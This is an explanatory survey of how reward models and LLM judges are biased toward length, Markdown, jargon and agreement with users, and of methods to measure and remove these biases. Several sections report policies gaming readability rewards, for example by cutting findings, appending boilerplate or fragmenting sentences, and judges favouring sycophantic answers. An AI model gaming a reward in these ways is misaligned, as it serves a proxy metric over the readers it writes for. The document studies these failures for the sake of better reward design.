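### Why a scorer's texts need rewriting twice

The same experiment is much cheaper with a scorer. A language model can rewrite thousands of responses with an instruction such as "make this longer, but change nothing else," and the researcher can compare the scores before and after. But the language model changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects spelling mistakes when it rewrites. If a reward model gives lower scores to text with misspelled words, almost any rewrite of a badly spelled response will raise its score.

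Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, dealt with this by rewriting each response twice. Suppose the original is long. GPT-4o shortens it, then lengthens the shortened version again, and the researchers compare only the two rewrites:

effect of length = r(lengthened again) − r(shortened)

If the original is short, the two steps come in the opposite order. Either way, the rewriter produces both of the texts compared, so any side effects of rewriting should affect both scores equally and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

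The researchers tested the method on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They created a misleading correlation by adding spelling mistakes only to reviews that start with one. A reward model gave one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening from "It was great" to "Great," but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite gives an estimated effect of −2.0 points for starting with a vowel. When GPT-4o then restored the original opening, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimate of zero. Across the dataset, the double rewrite gave an effect close to zero however many mistakes the researchers added, while the estimates from the single rewrite and from simply comparing original reviews moved further from zero as the mistakes increased.

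Reber and colleagues found that length and complexity affected the scores of real reward models much less than a comparison of unmodified responses suggested. They also compared a reward model called FsfairX with a later one from NCSOFT, whose developers had tried to correct several of FsfairX's biases. They estimate that the developers reduced length bias less than it seemed, and that the new model may have started to penalize complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of comparing unmodified responses. That may be right for some of the models they tested, but the experiments below show that it is too strong as a general claim.

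The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that these changes add the same amount to the reward whether or not the text has the feature. The first assumption is reasonable for spelling but doubtful for length. A model that lengthens a text tends to add an example or a new fact, while one that shortens it has to leave something out. These changes each occur in only one direction, so a second rewrite does not cancel them.

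### Five features, with people as the standard

Bharadwaj and colleagues combined double rewriting with human judgments to distinguish a scorer's faults from preferences that readers share. They used 100 queries for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreement with the user) and vagueness. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. The sycophancy queries all expressed an opinion, and the vagueness queries were about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote the responses and the rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, which required expert knowledge.

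The study measures skew, the share of pairs in which a scorer picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the scorer disagrees with the human majority. The four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average.

The features differ a good deal. The reward models picked the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but so did people, roughly, and the miscalibration was low. For jargon, the models' skew was 47.5% and the human figure was 20.9%. The models were thus close to indifferent to jargon, while people disliked it. Two sets of verdicts with these rates would disagree on about 48% of pairs if they had nothing to do with each other:

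0.475 × (1 − 0.209) + (1 − 0.475) × 0.209 ≈ 0.485

The actual disagreement was above 50%. On these pairs, the reward models' choices carried no useful information about which version people would choose.

Three commercial models prompted as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the more agreeable version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The researchers also correlated the change in each feature with the verdicts. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's. The opposite signs seem more important, because on average these features made people like a response slightly less and raised the model's score.

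Jargon shows how a reward model could have learned to favor a feature that people reject. When only one of two responses in the training data contained jargon, annotators chose that one 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people mostly rejected the version with jargon. A likely reason is that jargon in ordinary responses often comes with real expertise, whereas a rewrite adds only the jargon. A reward model trained on ordinary responses had little chance to learn to distinguish jargon from expertise.

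The human judgments on length are not very reliable. For the 89 length pairs with a clear majority, the reported agreement rate implies that all three annotators agreed on only about one in six, no better than expected from random answers. Yet the majority chose the shorter version in about two-thirds of these pairs, which is unlikely to be chance. People seem to have had a weak preference for brevity, but their individual verdicts were noisy. This noise inflates the miscalibration figure, because even a perfect scorer would disagree with random majorities. It does not explain the difference in skew, since random errors would have pulled the human figure toward 50% and closer to the models' 60.1%.

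### Crossing style with correctness

Agreement with people matters less when one answer is wrong. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies style and correctness independently. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect answers, so a reward model generally cannot succeed by recognizing which answer came from the better language model. The 1,327 prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety.

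In one example, a reward model gives 4.48 to a correct answer stating that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a mention of the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

Each correct and each incorrect answer comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In the chat category, correct answers average 40, 351 and 423 tokens (words or pieces of words) in these styles. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons:

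| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct, formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

Suppose a reward model adds c to an answer's score for being correct and s for having the more elaborate style. The correct answer's margin is then c + s in the easy comparisons, c in the normal ones and c − s in the hard ones. If style has no effect on the score, accuracy should be the same in all three. If accuracy in the hard comparisons is about 50%, style affects the score roughly as much as correctness does.

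In 2024, only seven of the top twenty models exceeded 50% accuracy on the hard comparisons. The model with the best overall score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Its accuracy on the hard comparisons was only 28.4% for mathematics and 30.7% for code. Newer models can have the same weakness if they learn from similar data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the dataset behind the reward models of Bharadwaj and colleagues. It scored 87.6% on easy comparisons, 70.6% on normal ones and 42.4% on hard ones.

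A reward model can score high on the hard split by favoring plain, short answers, so a high score there is not necessarily a good sign. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the top twenty models, scored 69.4% on the hard comparisons but only 57.5% on the easy ones. The gap between the two scores is therefore more informative than either one alone.

The test also assumes that a correct answer should always be preferred to an incorrect one. This is hard to dispute in mathematics, but in chat a reader could reasonably prefer an informative 400-token answer with one small error to a correct 40-token summary. Annotators checked the chat answers for correctness, but Liu and colleagues do not report which version people would choose when the styles differ.

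### Padding a correct solution

Fein and colleagues' mathematics test isolates length more directly. They had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model padded the correct solution to almost three times its length. A reward model may prefer the concise solution to the padded one, but it should rank each above the incorrect one equally often.

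None of the five reward models met this standard. The older DeBERTa model favored the padding, while several newer models, including Skywork-Qwen-8B, penalized it.

One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, shows why a correlation is a poor substitute for this test. Fein and colleagues count it among the models that penalize verbosity, yet its rewards correlate with length at +0.27 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of responses to many kinds of prompts. The longer responses in the benchmark were presumably better on average, or shared some other feature that the model rewards. Anyone who relied on the correlation alone and made the model less favorable to long answers would make its bias worse.

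Extra words cannot make a correct solution to a school mathematics problem more correct, so the penalty for padding might not extend to open questions, where a longer answer can cover more. The eight-billion-parameter model may also have introduced mistakes while padding some of the solutions, which would make a lower score reasonable.

### Judges and readers on length and Markdown

LLM judges vary at least as much. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them 50 pairs in which one response was an expansion of the other, intended to add words without adding facts. The average lengths were 64 and 178 words. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one:

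| Judge | Bias toward the longer response | Bias when asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

The right-hand column comes from a prompt that required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. This requirement moved GPT-4o from neutral to a clear preference for longer responses, so length bias depends on the prompt as well as the model.

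A second set of 25 pairs tested whether the judges could recognize useful length. The shorter response was a full answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was more complete. With the basic prompt, the judges picked the complete version in 88 to 100% of cases. A judge that picks the complete answers but does not favor the expansions, like Claude Sonnet 4 with the basic prompt, is probably responding to content. The expansions were an imperfect test of padding, however, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by their actual length.

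The study compared judges with human readers on formatting. It showed the judges the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, in both orders. On 30 of these pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Two human readers chose Markdown 57% of the time on average.

The evidence about people is weak, because one of the two readers was Soumik himself and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The rates also reflect both how strong a preference is and how consistently a reader or judge applies it. If two versions differ only in formatting, a perfectly consistent judge with a slight preference for Markdown will choose it every time, while a person with the same preference but less steady attention might choose it 57% of the time. Measuring the strength of the judge's preference requires testing it against a real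 difference in quality, as RM-Bench does for reward models.

The judges' preference for Markdown depended on the subject. On math and reasoning questions, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown in every comparison. On creative writing, Gemini's bias fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero, while GPT-4o leaned toward prose. Headings and lists are probably more useful in a technical answer than in a story, so some of this preference may be justified. These results date from spring 2025, and later models may behave differently.

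### Retraining on rewritten pairs

Rewritten pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for preference pairs in which neither response had the feature in question, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response. They then trained their reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, with the original chosen response still marked as better. For structure and jargon, they mixed in ordinary examples to keep the data realistic. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

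| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The method worked well for vagueness and jargon, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The result for length is less convincing. The models picked the longer version less often, but there is no clear sign that they agreed with people more. This is to be expected, because the response with added length always loses in the training examples, which teaches the models to penalize length whether or not readers want the extra explanation.

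Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, constructed two kinds of pairs to try to keep the reward model from simply learning to penalize long answers. In one kind, the content stays the same and the length changes. In the other, the length stays about the same and the content gets worse, for example because a detail is missing. The second kind gives the model differences in content to learn from.

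The researchers used the first kind of rewrite to find biased verdicts. If a reward model prefers response A to response B but reverses its preference when A is cut to B's length, the original preference probably depended on length. They called a pair biased when more than half of its rewritten versions reversed the verdict, and 47.4% of 49,861 pairs met this definition. The figure does not apply to preference data in general, because they selected pairs in which the preferred response was longer. It is also reliable only if GPT-4o-mini preserved the content when rewriting. An automatic check accepted about 99% of the rewrites, so either the rewrites were excellent or the check was lenient.

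After retraining, a three-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on cases where Chatbot Arena voters had preferred a much shorter response. Kim and colleagues conclude that they reduced length bias without harming overall performance, but a model that assigned rewards at random would do equally well on this test, since each case is a choice between two responses. The retrained model's accuracy on ordinary chat in the first version of RewardBench also fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, and its average on that benchmark was close to chance both before retraining (48.6%) and after (50.6%).

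A policy trained with the new reward model nonetheless did better than one trained with the old. Its responses were just over half as long, and an LLM judge gave it a 32.6% win rate against a Llama 2 chat model, up from 28.5% for the old policy. After a correction for length, the win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. So either the retrained reward model kept some useful signal that RewardBench did not measure, or removing the incentive to pad was enough to improve the policy.

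### No rewrite changes only one thing

Bharadwaj and colleagues' illustrative examples show how hard it is to keep the content fixed. Their short answer about exercise says that it improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds that one should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that cortisol levels fall, and a scorer could rate it higher because of these new claims. In the jargon example, healthy blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis." The Flesch–Kincaid grade rises from about 8 to about 30, but the sentence also grows from 9 words to 16, and most readers would no longer understand it. Any of these changes could explain a lower score for that version.

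The complexity rewrites of Reber and colleagues, the nearest thing to a test of reading level, have the same problem. A more complex version of a text can have longer words, longer sentences and more difficult ideas all at once. A cleaner test of sentence length would keep every word in place and change only the punctuation. "I moved the switch, so the lights went off" has a grade of about −0.3. Splitting it into "I moved the switch. So the lights went off" lowers the grade to −2.0 and keeps the causal link. If a scorer's verdicts shifted over many pairs like this, sentence length would very likely be the reason, although the punctuation also alters the emphasis slightly. Word length is harder to isolate, because few long words have a short synonym with exactly the same meaning and tone.

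Rewritten texts are also unusual. A reward model may give a low score to padding that GPT-4o produced on request, but a high score to the kind of length that emerges in training, which samples many ways of being long and reinforces those that raise the reward. Such a model would pass the rewriting test and still push the policy toward longer answers.

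## Studies of the reward model's internals and training data

In rewriting experiments, researchers change a text and compare the scores without examining the reward model's internals. Researchers who have the model's weights can also find where it represents a feature, remove that representation and score the same texts again. If they have the training data too, they can look for the preference pairs that led the model to reward the feature.

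A reward model is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state, a list of a thousand or more numbers, for every token of the text and passes it to the next layer. Most recent reward models calculate the reward by multiplying each number in the last token's final hidden state by a weight and adding up the results. This is written w·h, where w is the list of weights and h is the hidden state.

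### Finding a direction and removing it

Fein and colleagues looked for length in this final hidden state. They took the correct math solutions and the padded versions from their verbosity test, averaged the hidden states of each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

p = (average h of padded solutions − average h of concise solutions), scaled to length 1

This is a difference-of-means probe. The product p·h measures how far a response lies in the "padded" direction. To remove the direction, the researchers subtract that part of the hidden state:

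h′ = h − (p·h) p

The reward then changes by −(p·h)(w·p). Suppose p·h is 4 for a padded answer and 1 for a concise one, and w·p is 0.5. The padded answer loses 2 points and the concise one loses 0.5, which removes a 1.5-point bonus for padding. If w·p were zero, the reward would not change, even if the model represented padding. Projection therefore tests whether the score uses the feature.

The table shows how often each model ranked the correct solution above the wrong one, before and after the projection:

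| Reward model | Concise solution (%) | Padded solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The gap between the two columns shrank in every model, though only slightly in the last. DeBERTa lost its bias, but its accuracy was then a little below chance, because removing a proxy does not give a model the ability that the proxy was standing in for.

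The probe also worked outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, it lowered the rank correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and response length from 0.61 to 0.07, while the average accuracy of the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 selection on math problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less, probably because their rewards hardly depended on length among ordinary solutions to the same problem.

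Fein and colleagues compared projection with an earlier method that adjusts rewards using the overall relationship between reward and length. On open-ended prompts, the earlier method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all responses were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average correlation was 0.10 for the unmodified models, 0.12 with the earlier method and 0.04 with projection. The same-prompt correlation is the relevant one to minimize for best-of-N, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

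Projection also reduced a bias against uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer had lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After projection, adding the phrase changed each model's accuracy by no more than four points. Results for position bias, a preference for answers at certain places in a list, were more mixed. On multiple-choice math questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

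### Biases that resist projection

The method failed for sycophancy. The probe was the difference between responses that agree with an answer the user suggests and responses that do not, and it did not distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones. On one set of reasoning tasks, projection reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced agreement from 57.0% to 16.8% where the model had been wrong and the user was right. On math questions, projection raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and reduced its agreement with helpful ones from 96.3% to 27.6%.

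Fein and colleagues also count sensitivity to a model's style among the resistant biases. They measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37 for one pair of models. Some of this sensitivity could be justified, since a language model with a recognizable style may also write better answers.

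The evidence that style resists projection is weaker than the evidence that sycophancy does. The researchers tested style and length by training a linear classifier to recognize each feature from the hidden state, removing the direction it used, and training a second classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 for length, and the second averaged 0.63. For style, the first scored between 0.66 and 0.85, and the second averaged 0.55. Style was harder to detect than length, but removing one direction eliminated at least as large a share of the detectable signal.

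### Sparse autoencoders

A probe gives one direction, which may mix several things that happen to differ between the two groups. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a hidden state down further. It rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very long list, then tries to reconstruct the original from them. Its training minimizes

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

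The second term keeps most features at zero for any given text. Many of the remaining ones turn out to respond to something recognizable.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used existing autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B to find features that respond to Markdown formatting in six reward models built on that model. GPT-4.1 mini generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. The researchers looked for features whose activation was consistently much higher in the Markdown version. One responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. While the reward model processed a response, the researchers set the top ten features to zero and used the autoencoder to reconstruct the hidden states without them.

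Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard split of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy split, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and by 1.0 point on the normal split. The same procedure worked for politeness. Adding polite phrases to rejected responses had lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing the politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

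Sun and colleagues found most of the formatting features in layers 1 to 3 and conclude that models encode formatting early. But they searched only the first ten of 32 layers, because the autoencoders reconstructed later ones badly. Their result shows where these models detect formatting such as asterisks, but the step that raises the reward for it could be much later.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain hidden states from every response. In one model, this raised hard-split accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5% but cut easy-split accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8%. They infer that effective debiasing requires sparse features, which seems too strong because Fein and colleagues removed a single direction from the final layer by projection with little loss of accuracy. Projection removes only as much of the direction as a response contains, whereas subtraction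 removes the same amount from every response, even one with no formatting.

The sparse features affect more than bias. When the researchers removed the features they had found in one Skywork model from a reward model called Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard split but fell from 73.8% to 63.4% on the normal split, where style should not matter. They suggest that Tulu uses the same features to assess clarity or structure.

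### Describing what preference data rewards

Autoencoders can also describe a dataset. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues, introduced a method for this, which Verhoeven and colleagues reimplemented. The autoencoder takes the difference between numerical representations of the chosen and rejected responses and reconstructs it from about four of 32 features. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what they have in common. Another model then labels 300 pairs to check the description.

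The autoencoder learned features related to length, although the researchers had not specified length in advance. In PRISM, the pairs that reward models got right only after training on them often had a very brief chosen response, sometimes a single word. The pairs they got right with or without that training tended to have long, neutral and compliant chosen responses. In COMMUNITY, many of the features distinguished lists from continuous prose.

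The descriptions are not always reliable. Their correlation with the features they describe ranged from 0.22 to 0.79, and Verhoeven and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the features that Movva and colleagues had reported, even when they tried other models to represent the responses and other settings for the autoencoder. The method is useful for suggesting proxies to test, but describing a feature of the data does not show that a reward model uses it.

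### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues linked individual preference pairs to the behavior of the trained model. They sampled 400 versions of their nine-billion-parameter reward model, each with weights close to the original and still good on the training data. They recorded each version's loss on the training pairs and on the three RM-Bench splits.

If the versions that do better on a certain pair also tend to do better on the hard split, giving that pair more weight in training should lower the hard-split loss. The estimated size of the effect is the pair's susceptibility:

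χ = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

The researchers calculated three susceptibilities for each of 74,508 pairs, one per split. A negative susceptibility means that more weight on the pair lowers the loss on that split. They then solved for the smallest changes in the pairs' weights that should raise the loss on the easy split and lower it on the other two.

An ordinary pair has a weight of 1. The new weights averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.56, and about 5% were negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the model learned to prefer the response originally marked as worse. The calculation is strictly valid only for small changes, and these were large, so the real test was to retrain the model. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs:

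| Test | Original (%) | Reweighted (%) | Reweighted by subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The gain on the hard split varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat and from 21.4% to 35.2% in mathematics, but only from 29.1% to 29.4% in code. The overall figure is an average of four subjects, so chat accounts for 9.0 of the 14.2 points gained.

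The worst side effect was on harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Accuracy on the easy version of these items fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues looked for similar pairs in the training data and found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and more than a quarter had swapped labels.

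The researchers then reset these weights to 1 and retrained the model. Accuracy on the harmless questions recovered to 83.0%, and the overall gain on the hard split remained. This is good evidence that the low weights caused most of the damage. Length only partly explains why these pairs had low weights, since other pairs with an equally large difference in length, but no refusal, had an average weight of 0.56.

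The last column of the table shows results for a finer target with separate losses for five kinds of prompt. It largely avoided the problem with harmless questions but did worse on RewardBench 2, perhaps partly because it gave less weight to a large group of pairs whose rejected responses came from an untuned model and were often garbled. These pairs seem useful for learning quality, but they helped the model more on the easy split than on the hard one.

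### A rule based on length alone

The new weights correlated with the difference in word count at only −0.23. To see whether length alone could produce the same result, Wang and colleagues tried a simpler rule:

weight = 0.966 − (0.563 / 0.228) × z ≈ 0.97 − 2.47z

Here z is the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's, measured in standard deviations from the average difference. Pairs with z above 1 or below −1 kept a weight of 1. In a single run, the model learned to prefer short, plain answers. Its accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0% on the hard split, but fell from 87.6% to 46.3% on the easy split and from 74.0% to 64.6% on RewardBench 2.

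The rule did worse partly because it treats all long responses alike, including those that are longer because they contain more of what the user needs, and partly because it is very aggressive. The weight turns negative once z exceeds 0.39 and reaches −1.5 at z = 1, so the model trains on reversed labels for many pairs in which the better answer is moderately longer. The researchers describe the rule as matched in scale to their own weights, but length-based weights with the same spread, applied to all pairs, would have a slope of only 0.56, not 2.47. They acknowledge that a better-tuned rule might work, so the comparison rules out this version but not length-based reweighting in general.

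### Less bias or different errors

The main reweighting hardly changed the model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench, but it changed which errors the model made. In chat, the model scored an elaborate wrong answer above a plainer correct one 70% of the time before the reweighting and 34% after. It scored a plain wrong answer above a more elaborate correct one 9.5% of the time before and 34.5% after. The reweighting could have produced this pattern by removing a bonus for elaborate answers or by adding a penalty for them.

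A model that ignored style should be about equally accurate on all three splits. In chat, the reweighted model scored 65.5% on the easy split, 74.3% on the normal split and 65.9% on the hard split. It no longer favored one style on average, but it was less accurate when the styles differed, so style probably still influenced its choices, in different directions for different prompts. In mathematics and code, the old bias was still clear, with gaps of more than 40 percentage points between the easy and hard splits.

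Another problem is that Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success. Accuracy fell slightly on RewardBench 2, which is only a partly independent check because they consulted it when choosing their settings.

The length probe may also remove more than length. To pad the math solutions, Fein and colleagues asked for more explanation, more detail in each step and additional context, so the probe represents explanation as well as word count. This does little harm when solutions are judged only on correctness. For open-ended prompts, they built a new probe from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses, and the longest are often more complete. After projection, four of the five models selected responses that an LLM judge preferred to the original selections, and one selected worse ones. But these win rates are statistically corrected for length, which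 could hide a loss of completeness.

The clearest sign of improvement would be higher accuracy on the hard split without a loss on the easy one. Skywork-Llama-8B comes close, with 97.0% on the easy split, 95.0% on the normal one and 86.5% on the hard one, according to figures that Wang and colleagues reproduce. Its developers achieved this with better training data. But the model also ranked correct math solutions lower when they were padded, so high scores on all three splits do not rule out length bias.

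### Sentence complexity and grade level

None of these studies located sentence complexity or grade level inside a scorer. Wang and colleagues compared their weights with counts of characters, words, paragraphs, list items, headings and capitalized words, but not with words per sentence or syllables per word. Verhoeven and colleagues used those two statistics to predict when a reward model would be right, which does not show whether the model computes them.

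Probes could also be used to test whether a reward model relies on sentence complexity or reading level. A researcher could train a probe on pairs of texts that differ only in where the sentences end, project the direction it finds out of the model's activations, and see whether the rewards change. Finding the direction would not be enough to show that it affects the reward, because a language model probably keeps track of sentence boundaries either way. A probe for grade level would be harder to interpret because it would mix sentence length with word length and subject.

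## Training experiments: what happens when a text statistic is rewarded

Training experiments are easiest to interpret when researchers chose the rewarded statistic themselves, because they then know exactly what the policy had an incentive to do.

### A readability formula as the reward

*Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (Wang, Sterman and colleagues, 2024) trained a two-billion-parameter model to rewrite scientific abstracts for people without a college degree. The starting model had already been trained on 3,030 pairs of abstracts and plainer "significance statements" from the journal *PNAS*, but its rewrites still averaged 15.5 on the Automated Readability Index, which is college level.

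In pilot experiments where the index was the only reward, the model often compressed an abstract into a very short summary, sometimes a single sentence. Because the index uses averages, leaving out a finding carries no penalty and removes any hard words used to describe it.

Adding text can also improve the score. Some of the trained models ended their rewrites with phrases like "All rights reserved." In a rewrite with six 18-word sentences and an average of five letters per word, adding that phrase would lower the average sentence length from 18 to 15.9 words. The index would fall by about one grade, even though the three added words are longer than average.

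The researchers then replaced the index with a reward in two parts:

reward = 4.0 × (word accessibility) − b × (words per sentence)

Word accessibility is based on the logarithm of a word's frequency in English Wikipedia, so "big" scores higher than "colossal." The researchers tried several values of b. The table shows the averages on 200 test abstracts, including those for a model trained on the index itself:

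| Model | Readability index | Words per sentence | Characters per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Trained on the index | 12.6 | 16.4 | 5.0 |
| Two-part reward, b = 0.05 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 4.8 |
| Two-part reward, b = 0.2 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 4.9 |

The second and fourth models have almost the same grade but reached it differently. The index gives words per sentence a weight of 0.5, so shorter sentences account for about 2.1 grades of the second model's 2.9-grade drop. Its words did not become significantly more common. Shorter sentences account for about half of the fourth model's drop. The third model's sentences did not get shorter, so its drop came from its words. These results fit what Kincaid and colleagues wrote in 1975, that sentence length is much easier to manipulate than word length.

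Too much weight on sentence length also made training unstable. With b = 0.5, the weight in the index, training collapsed after a few hundred steps, and Wang and colleagues consistently saw the same collapse when they trained on the index itself. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it. The figures in the table come from checkpoints the researchers saved just before the text began to deteriorate, so they do not reflect the collapse. The researchers rated about ten rewrites per model themselves and did not test whether the public understood the rewrites better.

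### Guards against shortcuts

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, built protection against such shortcuts into the reward. Their model, based on GPT-2, simplified paragraphs of news. Its reward was a product of scores between 0 and 1:

reward = simplicity × fluency × salience × guardrails

If three of these scores are 1 and the fourth is 0, their average is 0.75 but their product is 0. Multiplying the scores therefore prevents the model from making up for a 0 on one by doing well on the others.

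The simplicity score depended partly on the Flesch–Kincaid grade, but a lower grade was not always better, because Laban and colleagues set a target drop based on articles that educators had rewritten for schools. For a paragraph between grades 4 and 12, the target drop was half its grade, minus 1.9, so a tenth-grade paragraph was supposed to drop by 3.1 grades. The salience score measured how well another model could fill in blanks in the original after seeing the simplified version. The guardrails set the whole reward to zero if the output was less than 60% or more than 150% of the original's length, or if it named a person, place or organization that the original did not.

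The researchers also trained versions with one part of the reward missing. Without the fluency score, the model broke a passage about NASA's Curiosity rover into fragments such as "celebrated." Without the salience score, it left out that the rover was on Mars. Without the simplicity score, its output scored as harder to read than the original on readability measures.

A model could learn to exploit a fixed fluency score, for example by changing capitalization, so Laban and colleagues added a classifier that they kept retraining to distinguish the model's latest outputs from real paragraphs. In a test of the finished system, people completed a comprehension task 18% faster on average with its output than with the original text, and were about as accurate. A readability formula can evidently be part of a useful reward when other scores penalize ways of exploiting it.

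Newer systems differ widely in how many safeguards their rewards include. *RLDE* (2026), a system for editing documents, rewards Flesch Reading Ease but also penalizes lost meaning and changes in length, because its designers expected that without these penalties the system might delete text to make it more readable. By contrast, the reward in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) has only four parts: length up to 50 words, the share of distinct words, a bonus for punctuation and a penalty for very short outputs. Fifty different words followed by a period would get the maximum reward, even if they explained nothing about medicine.

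### Rewarding similarity to human prose

The target in *Keep it Simple* limits how far a statistic should move. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, applied the same idea to twelve features of style, including sentence length, word length, paragraphs and punctuation. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to continue stories by novelists, including winners of the Nobel Prize, so they had a human original to compare with each output. For each feature they calculated

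z = |value in the output − value in the human original| / (standard deviation among human texts)

A feature scores 1 if z is at most 1. The score then falls linearly until z reaches 4, after which it stays at a fixed minimum. Sentences that are much too long lose as much as sentences that are much too short, whereas a readability formula always gives shorter sentences a better grade. The researchers then multiplied the average of the twelve scores by a score from an LLM judge, whose rubric they had optimized to rank expert writing above model writing.

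They compared this combined reward with the judge's score alone:

| Feature | Human originals | Before training | Judge only | Judge and style features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
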